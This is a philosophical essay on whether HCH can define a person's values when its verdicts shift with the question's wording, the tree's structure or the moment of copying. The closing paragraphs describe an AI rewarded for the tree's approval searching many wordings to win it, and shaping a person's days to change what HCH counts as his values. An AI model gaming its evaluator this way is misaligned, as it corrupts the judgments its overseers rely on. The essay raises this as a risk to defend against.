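Accepting only what holds under every wording doesn't require assigning weights to the wordings. Philosophers call this method supervaluation. Williams (2013), in *Decision making under indeterminacy*, calls an admissible way of making everything precise a "sharpening". A claim is determinately true if it is true on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it is true on some and false on others.

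Suppose each wording counts as a sharpening, and the best option on that sharpening is the one with the highest average score under that wording. "The clinic is best" and "the wetland is best" are then both indeterminate, but "either the clinic or the wetland is best" is determinately true because it holds under both wordings. The fund can therefore rule out the split, even though no fact determines which project it should choose. Somebody still has to decide which wordings are admissible, because adding just one under which the split is best would make this conclusion indeterminate too.

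Ruling out a good compromise just because nobody ranks it first may seem foolish. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a well-known case in which 100 miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, as the water rises. Blocking the right shaft saves all of them, blocking the wrong one drowns all of them, and if neither is blocked, ten die. Blocking neither is certain not to be the best option, but it is the sensible one, because fifty would die on average if the rescuers guessed.

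In that case there is a fact about where the miners are. Williams asks what to do when there is no such fact. Alpha, who is entirely selfish, is about to enter a machine that will change him so much that it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out, Omega, is him. He can pay $100 now so that Omega receives thousands. If Alpha is Omega, paying is worth 100 to him and refusing is worth 10. If he isn't, paying is worth −100 and refusing −90. Somebody with an ordinary 50% chance of surviving could average these numbers to get 0 for paying and −40 for refusing, so he would pay.

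Williams rejects this kind of averaging when the matter is indeterminate. On his view, Alpha may do any act that is best on some sharpening, but no other act, and should choose among the permitted acts at random, giving each a chance equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it. Similarly, if it is indeterminate whether a patient is still alive, doctors may give an excellent but expensive treatment or none, but not a cheap and mediocre one.

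This seems to forbid the split even when it scores 70, but that depends on whether a mixture of two admissible wordings also counts as a sharpening. Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, represents a conflict between two values by leaving their weights indeterminate within some range. With weight w on the lives wording, the clinic's average score is 44 + 40w and the wetland's is 76 − 40w, so a split that scores 70 is best whenever w is between 0.15 and 0.65. If the admissible weights run from 0.2 to 0.6, the split is best on every sharpening and the fund must choose it. If the two wordings are the only sharpenings, w is either 0 or 1, and the fund must not choose the split.

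The miners' case raises a different question, whether Hugh is ignorant of his own values or they are indeterminate. If one of the wordings reveals what he really values and nobody knows which, splitting the fund is a sensible hedge. If his values are indeterminate, there is no risk of error to hedge against, although Hugh might still like a compromise for its own sake.

Random choices also have to be consistent over time. The fund might draw "clinic" in January and buy a site, then draw "wetland" in June and sell the site at a loss. Each step would be permissible on its own, but the sequence is worse than buying the wetland in January. Williams's solution is to stop consulting any sharpening under which one's past actions were wrong. After January, the fund would ignore the habitat wording in decisions about this project, so the first draw would settle much of what it later decides.

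He also observes that small improvements don't resolve a real conflict of values. If a donor added 0.5% to the clinic's budget, Hugh would probably remain torn, whereas he would choose the clinic if the two projects had been exactly tied. Following the most common answer treats both situations alike, because if the copies are evenly divided and the extra money sways one of them, the clinic wins.

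### Spread, muddle and distance

An alternative is to report how indeterminate the answer is and act less when the indeterminacy is large. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed an early scheme of this kind for an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He used three measures, which he called ad hoc:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable or random the result is. A person may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
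- **Muddle** is how far the person contradicts himself. He may not want the banana if he gets it, and complain if he doesn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now.

Hugh's 80% under the lives wording would count as spread. The conflict between his answers to the two wordings is closer to muddle, especially if he would regret losing the wetland once he had the clinic, and regret losing the clinic once he had the wetland. Distance could be small for a tree with two levels, whose reasons Hugh could read in an afternoon, and enormous for a tree containing millions of years of thinking.

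In Yudkowsky's scheme, spread, muddle and distance all reduce the AI's influence, and they weaken instructions to do something more quickly than instructions not to do something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody can understand today. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. If spread and muddle are too large, the AI leaves the question open and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down.

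By the end of the same essay, he had partly changed his mind. He worried that strict requirements for agreement would make a poor initial design too hard to replace, and he moved the rules about influence to a list of possible later additions.

Withholding action works best when waiting does little harm. Here, waiting would do serious harm, because the wetland will disappear in the meantime and patients will die without the clinic. A preference for preventing irreversible losses doesn't help the fund choose, since both losses are irreversible. Somebody would also have to decide how much spread or muddle in the answers is too much to act on.

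### Can the tree choose its own weights?

The fund could ask the tree itself how much weight to give the lives wording. But this question also has more than one wording. Suppose the tree answers 0.6 when the question mentions lives and 0.3 when it mentions the habitat. To combine these two answers, somebody again needs a weight. If they use the same w, it has to satisfy

w = 0.6w + 0.3(1 − w)

The only solution is w = 3/7, or about 0.43, which makes the tree return "clinic" about 51% of the time. The regress can therefore end in a unique answer, because repeating the calculation converges to 3/7 from any starting weight, for the same reason that depth stopped mattering when Hugh relied only partly on his copies.

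The calculation gives a single weight because each wording leads the copies to give the other considerable weight. If the answers were 1 and 0, the equation would become w = w, and any weight would satisfy it. The calculation also assumes that averaging is the right way to combine the two answers. If one instead adopts the answer given under whichever wording currently has more weight, both 0.6 and 0.3 are stable. Starting above one half leads to 0.6 and a 60% chance of "clinic", while starting below it leads to 0.3 and a 55% chance of "wetland".

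Asking the tree to choose the rule is harder, because interpreting its reply already requires a rule. Suppose 60% of the copies want a simple majority to decide such questions, and 40% want to require two-thirds. The fund then keeps whichever rule it starts with, because 60% is enough to keep the majority rule but not enough to replace the two-thirds rule. If 55% of the answers favour the clinic, the fund builds it under the majority rule but not under the two-thirds rule.

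Yudkowsky accepted that something has to come first: "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He hoped that a satisfactory starting procedure could design a better one, and he thought that different starting procedures might converge or end in different places. He would not mind several endpoints as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. But if HCH defines what Hugh values, the fund must choose a rule for reading his values off the tree before it can use them to judge between the endpoints.

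## Does indeterminacy defeat HCH as a definition of a person's values?

The need to choose a rule before reading the tree suggests an argument against using HCH to define what a person values:

1. A definition of somebody's values should pick out one standard.
2. HCH picks one out only after somebody has chosen the wording, the rules of the tree and the moment at which to copy the person.
3. Nothing independent of the person's values justifies those choices.
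4. So HCH does not define the person's values.

The third premise includes the word "independent" because Hugh's values may well favour one tree over another. But the tree is supposed to define those values, so using them to choose the tree would be circular.

The second premise is true of the clinic question but not of every question. If somebody asked whether the fund should burn its money, almost any tree would return "no", whatever the tree's depth or the question's wording. The objection therefore has to be assessed separately for each question, and it shows at most that HCH leaves some of Hugh's values undefined. Nobody knows how many, because nobody has measured how often reasonable trees return different answers.

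Defining HCH also involves more choices than the premise lists. Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, counts HCH among several "reflection procedures" and describes the decisions their designers face. Years of solitary thought could make a person lonely or bored, but any company would influence him. If the outside world is paused while he reflects, he may feel less urgency about problems that would normally move him. A copy of Hugh who spends a day on question B meets no patients and sees no birds, which may affect how much he cares about either.

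### Is any tree neutral?

The fullest case for the third premise comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It concerns idealization procedures in general, meaning any specified process of reflection whose outcome is taken to settle what a person values. In a conclusion Gloor quotes, Carlsmith doubts that such procedures can supply a "privileged and authoritative" standard, even a subjective one. A reason for choosing one procedure could come from outside the person's attitudes, from his current attitudes, or from those he would have after reflection, and Carlsmith argues that none of these can justify the choice.

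One outside source would be objective moral facts. If they exist, the best tree is the one whose answers match them most reliably. But *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that alignment then becomes a problem of estimation instead of specification. HCH would be a way to find the right values and would no longer define them. People would also have to know some of the facts already to tell which tree's answers matched them.

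Without such facts, full information seems the most neutral standard. A man might want his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot that feels nothing. Telling him this would correct his mistake without giving him new goals. And if he knew everything, no further discovery could change his mind.

This works well for an agent whose goal is separate from its beliefs. A robot with "make paperclips" written into its code could learn everything and keep the same goal. But Hugh's desires, beliefs and habits are tangled together, and reflection has to turn them into something coherent. We can't require reflection to leave his values unchanged, because this kind of definition says his values are whatever reflection produces.

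Full information may also leave more than one outcome possible. A novel could contain no false statements and still regularly turn altruists into egoists. Hugh, an altruist, would call this brainwashing before he read the novel and insight afterwards. A fully informed Hugh has read every book, but his reaction to the later ones may depend on which he read first. Two versions of him who read the books in different orders could know all the same facts and still want different things.

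The worry about order also applies to HCH, because the order in which Hugh settles his subquestions can change the verdict. The appeal to full information does not apply, since the copies know only what Hugh knows. HCH has one advantage, which is that every copy in the tree is an ordinary Hugh whose reasoning he could follow. A being that knew everything would need a mind so unlike Hugh's that he might see no reason to trust it. But Hugh could not follow three million years of reasoning, so a large tree's verdict might still look alien to him.

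Success on questions with known answers, such as chess problems, may not show which tree to use for values. We trust a method that does well at chess because it finds the truth. If there is no independent truth about whether the clinic outweighs the wetland, success at chess gives little reason to prefer a tree with ten levels to one with five.

Any limit on the process also looks arbitrary. If ten copies may think for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies, or a million years, or another team to check every step? Idealization procedures in general have this problem, because one can always name a larger limit. HCH has the additional problem that removing the limit can bring back several solutions, while the answers may never converge on one as the limit is raised.

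### Can Hugh choose the tree?

Hugh's own preference may not settle which tree is right, because he may favour different trees on different days, depending on the weather, his breakfast or the book he has just finished. If someone asks him which day's choice best represents how he wants to work out his values, his answer may depend on the same influences. There is a fact about what he would choose in each situation, but treating one choice as his real plan and the rest as noise is an interpretation, and the facts may support several.

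This applies fully to HCH. It is the problem of when to copy Hugh, but one step earlier, and a depth budget cannot help because Hugh has to choose before the tree exists. *The Specification Trap* makes a similar point about meta-preferences (preferences about how to resolve conflicts between other preferences). These are also values, so they can conflict in the same way.

Even if Hugh had firm views about procedures, there would be two difficulties. First, his trust in a certain tree is only one of his attitudes, and it is unclear why it should overrule all the others. Suppose he wants a colleague to fail and also wishes he didn't want that. Both are desires, and it takes some argument to show that the second should win merely because it is about the first. Second, he might be wrong to trust the tree. If the tree's answer was that he should abandon something he cherished, he could reasonably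 take that as evidence against the tree, but a definition that fixed his choice of tree in advance would rule that out.

A related view is that human values are underdetermined, so making them precise always involves a value judgment. On this view, the Americans whose answers about foreign reporters depended on question order mostly had no settled opinion to uncover. They had loose attachments to press freedom and to national security, and the first question brought one of these to mind. Similarly, a man can decide that his behaviour when drunk reveals his true values, but he will probably be sober when he decides. Copies of Hugh made while he was drunk might decide differently from copies made while he was sober.

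This supports the third premise, but a choice that involves values can still be a good one. Copying Hugh when he is sober and rested seems better than copying him drunk, and nearly everybody would agree, usually including Hugh. The difficulty comes when two reasonable choices, such as copying him on Monday or on Thursday, lead to opposite verdicts.

### Can a wiser Hugh choose it?

The remaining option is to use whichever tree Hugh would choose after reflection. This is circular unless we specify the kind of reflection. Similarly, telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure doesn't help, because the group disagrees about which procedure is best.

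Accepting any tree that would select itself doesn't resolve the indeterminacy, because this test is too easy to pass. Someone who brainwashed Hugh into valuing only paperclips could also make him believe that the brainwashing had shown him what really matters. If each of 1,000 candidate trees had a 10% chance of selecting itself as the one that should define Hugh's values, about 100 would pass. The real chance may well be higher, because if Hugh concludes in one tree that patients matter most, he has a reason to recommend that tree.

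Small steps might avoid the worst of this. Today's Hugh could approve a slightly better-rested and better-informed Hugh, who would approve the next improvement, and so on. This seems sensible while the improvements are obvious. In later steps, Hugh would have to balance his conflicting desires, and the early steps could affect how he did so. A series that began by making Hugh calmer might produce a quite different Hugh from one that began by making him more compassionate.

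Hugh could also stop looking for a justification and appoint a particular tree to speak for him, as two companies appoint an arbitrator. In the passage that Gloor quotes, Carlsmith says that a person's hypothetical selves can't tell him what to value "unless you choose to let them". I think appointing a tree is the best answer to the third premise, because an appointment can be legitimate even if other candidates were just as good.

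But the tree's authority then comes from Hugh's decision, not from anything special about HCH, and he can withdraw that authority when he hears the answer. Gloor adds a reason not to delegate too much to the tree. If Hugh is competent to design a tree, he may be just as competent to form his own convictions about clinics and wetlands, since he has far more experience of those than of consulting copies of himself.

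### Would different trees end in the same place?

None of these choices would matter if all reasonable trees eventually agreed. Christiano's essay on considered judgment gave one reason to hope they would. A four-year-old with a question-answering machine would not reach sensible views on political economy, and neither would an adult who had only a few seconds per question. But an adult with several days knows to ask how to approach a question and has time to use the answer. Christiano thought there was a good chance that this adult has passed a threshold the child has not. Everyone above the threshold would end up playing chess perfectly, but it is much less clear that they would all end up with the same values.

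Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that different people probably would not converge on the same moral views through reflection. It compares reflection to a partly random walk. People who start from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, but they may be far apart after a hundred miles. Likewise, people may agree on moral questions today partly because nobody has reflected for very long.

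In a simple model, two trees' views keep drifting apart unless something pulls them back towards a common point. Suppose the trees start with the same view, and each moves its view one unit in a random direction at every step. After n steps, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the views is √(2n), which is about 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. If something pulls both views a tenth of the way back towards a common point before each step, the distance levels off at about 3.2.

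Correcting factual mistakes and contradictions pulls people somewhat toward agreement, but Forethought considers this pull far too weak to guarantee convergence if there are no objective moral facts. Two people who became classical utilitarians, and so wanted as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on which experiences are the happiest. Their methods of reflection could also differ, for example in how much weight they give to intuition over simplicity, or in how far they let reflection change their original views.

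Hugh's trees are more likely to agree than two strangers are, because they all start from nearly the same man. Forethought expects advanced AI to let each person run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points, which would show how much the endpoints vary. If they all agreed, the objection's second premise would be false.

Even so, the trees might agree for a bad reason, such as an attractor that captures all of them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns of a further weakness in language models: when used to reconcile moral principles and judgments, they may produce polished reconciliations where real disagreement remains, or safe abstractions that leave open whose interests must yield. A tree built from such models might report under every wording that Hugh favours "a balanced approach to health and nature", which would not help the fund.

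Some people think the mere possibility of convergence is reason enough to defer to reflection. If procedures converge, anyone who relied on his present convictions will have missed the answer. If they don't, all the outcomes are equally good, so deferring costs nothing. Gloor discusses this bet in terms of whether careful thinkers would all settle on one morality, and replies that it is free only for people without settled convictions. Let c be the chance of convergence, G what Hugh gains by deferring if it happens, and L what he loses by deferring if it doesn't. Deferring is worthwhile if

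cG > (1 − c)L

The bet assumes that L is zero. But suppose Hugh has spent thirty years protecting wetlands, and reflection might lead him to give this up only because of the order in which he heard the arguments. By his own standards that would be a loss, and Gloor thinks such a loss is as bad as missing the true morality. If G and L are equal, Hugh should defer only if convergence is more likely than not. Someone who feels torn, or who has barely looked at the alternatives, has much less to lose and good reason to keep reflecting.

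### Does a definition have to give one answer?

The first premise may be too strong. Some men are clearly bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs make a man bald. HCH could likewise define Hugh's values well enough in clear cases and leave the clinic as a borderline case.

The trees may also agree about a great deal even if they never agree about the clinic. Probably few reflective Hughs would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. If all reasonable trees reject something, it is determinately bad by Hugh's standards, in the supervaluationist sense. Hugh might even prefer any of the trees' ideal worlds to the one he would create without further reflection.

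This reply preserves HCH as a partial definition of a person's values. Somebody still has to decide which trees are reasonable, but the exact choice matters less, because adding another sensible tree will rarely make brick-eating acceptable. However, a single tree that has gone badly wrong could break unanimity on almost anything. Requiring only 95 of 100 trees to agree would prevent that, but somebody would also have to choose that threshold.

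*Position* (2026) goes further and proposes a minimum standard that does not depend on extrapolating anyone's wishes. The standard requires AI systems to be accurate, honest, competent and bound by predictable rules, because these things are necessary for achieving almost any set of goals. People can already check some of them against outside evidence. The two approaches would conflict if every one of Hugh's trees approved of some kindly deception, because agreement among the trees would permit it but the minimum standard would not. The standard limits what an AI may do for Hugh without defining what he values, so it does not resolve the wetland case.

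Hugh's own values may also be indefinite. Gloor calls a person's values "under-defined" if even complete knowledge of his beliefs and psychology would not identify one set of values as his. He compares this to athletic fitness, which can mean the body of a marathon runner or that of a sprinter. An athlete may feel drawn to one of these or have no preference. Gloor sees nothing wrong with under-defined values in someone who understands his options, but thinks they are a problem if the person would have reflected differently had he known that no answer already existed.

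If Hugh is undecided in this way, a definition that always returned one answer would misdescribe him. A better first premise would be that a definition should give a definite answer exactly when the person's values are settled. HCH then fails only if its verdicts vary when Hugh's values are settled, or agree when they are unsettled.

### Is the indecision in Hugh or in the tree?

We can't tell why verdicts differ just from the fact that they do. Gloor remarks that if different runs of a reflection procedure end differently, this suggests that something about how people reflect is unreliable. But we would also expect a reliable procedure to end differently across runs if the person had no settled view.

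Some causes are easy to identify. If the split disappears once Hugh corrects a misleading word or learns how big the clinic is, it came from the question. Another test is to give the copies more time. Suppose the gap between how often the lives and habitat wordings lead to "clinic" is 50 percentage points when each copy has an hour, 30 with a day, 26 with a week and 25 with a month. About half of the original gap then seems due to haste. The rest might reflect Hugh's own indecision, or something that more time doesn't change, such as which morning he was copied.

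A researcher could test whether a split in the answers comes from Hugh's own indecision or from the tree by changing the process. They could copy Hugh on other days, let the copies talk freely, or replace the tree with a single Hugh who thinks for a year. If the split persisted through all these changes, Hugh himself would probably be undecided, but if it appeared only with the tree, the tree would be the more likely cause.

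The real Hugh can also provide evidence. If he has chosen clinics over wetlands for years, however the choice was described, and is content with the results, a tree whose answers split evenly has probably introduced the indecision. A tree can also hide indecision, because repeated majority votes magnify a slight lean and may produce unanimous answers to a question on which Hugh is torn.

But his later satisfaction depends on when somebody asks. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events τ by how far the person supports it from the standpoint of his preferences at the end:

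J(τ) = D(τ; θ_T)

Here θ_T stands for his preferences at the final time T, and D measures his support for what happened. The paper notes that the result depends on T. Hugh may be glad of the clinic after one year and miss the birds after ten. Living near a busy clinic may also change what he cares about, in which case his approval would partly result from the choice it is supposed to assess.

These tests are a problem for anyone who treats HCH as the whole definition of Hugh's values. If his values are by definition whatever the tree returns, its verdicts cannot misrepresent them, and no split can be an artefact. Anyone who calls a split an artefact is trusting other evidence about Hugh, such as his past choices or his reaction to the verdict. That is reasonable, but it treats HCH as one piece of evidence about his values among others. The objection therefore succeeds against HCH as a complete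 and final standard. It is much weaker against the partial definition, and weaker still against using HCH only to get good advice.

### When is a good enough answer enough?

Irving and Amanda Askell take this more practical approach in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They start from the idea that alignment could aim at the answers people would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time and help avoiding their biases. HCH provides something like the time and perhaps some of the help, but none of the missing knowledge. Irving and Askell say it is unclear whether this ideal is well defined for actual humans, and they expect disagreements to persist even if people reach it.

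They don't think this makes alignment hopeless, because an AI can recognise what it doesn't know and choose actions that work however the uncertainty turns out, or leave the matter to further human deliberation. They admit that doing nothing isn't always an option, as when a driver whose brakes have failed must swerve left or right, but believe that for long-term safety it is usually a safe fallback. In an interview, Clearer Thinking's *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), Irving added that an AI assistant needs to know less about human values than an AI that acts on its own. He hoped developers could choose tasks with enough room for error that imprecise definitions would be good enough.

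Christiano's willingness to settle for a very good answer fits this approach. Whether settling is safe depends on how badly each acceptable answer scores by the standards of the others. Suppose two trees disagree about where to put the clinic, and each gives its own site 84 points and the other site 83. Following the wrong tree then loses only one point. But in the earlier choice between clinic and wetland, the copies' average scores put saving the wetland 48 points lower than building the clinic under the lives wording, and building the clinic 32 points lower than saving the wetland under the habitat wording. Both verdicts are acceptable in the sense that a reasonable tree returns them, but neither is a small mistake if the other tree is right.

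The importance of indeterminacy also depends on how long a decision lasts. If the points measure the benefit for one year, and the fund can change its mind after a year, choosing the wetland loses at most 48 points by the lives standard before somebody corrects it. If the choice lasts for thirty years, it loses 1,440. Rerunning the tree every year with an updated Hugh would help only if the fund can still change its choice. *The Specification Trap* makes the related point that a system which people regularly retrain on new preferences still pursues a fixed target between updates.

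Standards that differ only slightly can also lead to very different outcomes when pursued hard. Forethought gives the example of two theories of wellbeing, one based on pleasure and the other on satisfied preferences. Both favour better health today, so it hardly matters which one a health minister holds. With far more advanced technology, the first might lead towards a state of undifferentiated bliss with few preferences left to satisfy, which would be a poor life according to the second. Two trees that give a village fund the same advice might therefore give very different advice to an AI with control over the distant future.

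Variation is most dangerous when somebody who wants a particular verdict can choose the wording. Suppose there are 20 fair-looking ways to describe a harmful project, and each independently has a 5% chance of leading the tree to approve it. Someone who picks one description at random has a 5% chance of getting approval, but someone who can try all 20 has a 64% chance of getting it at least once. With 100 descriptions, that chance rises to 99%.

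An AI rewarded for getting the tree's approval would have a reason to search this way. The fund could make this harder by fixing the wording before anyone knows which projects are on offer, or by drawing it at random afterwards. But neither rule protects Hugh's starting state. If his verdict depends on how he spent the afternoon before somebody copied him, an AI that can influence how he spends his afternoons can also change what HCH defines as his values.
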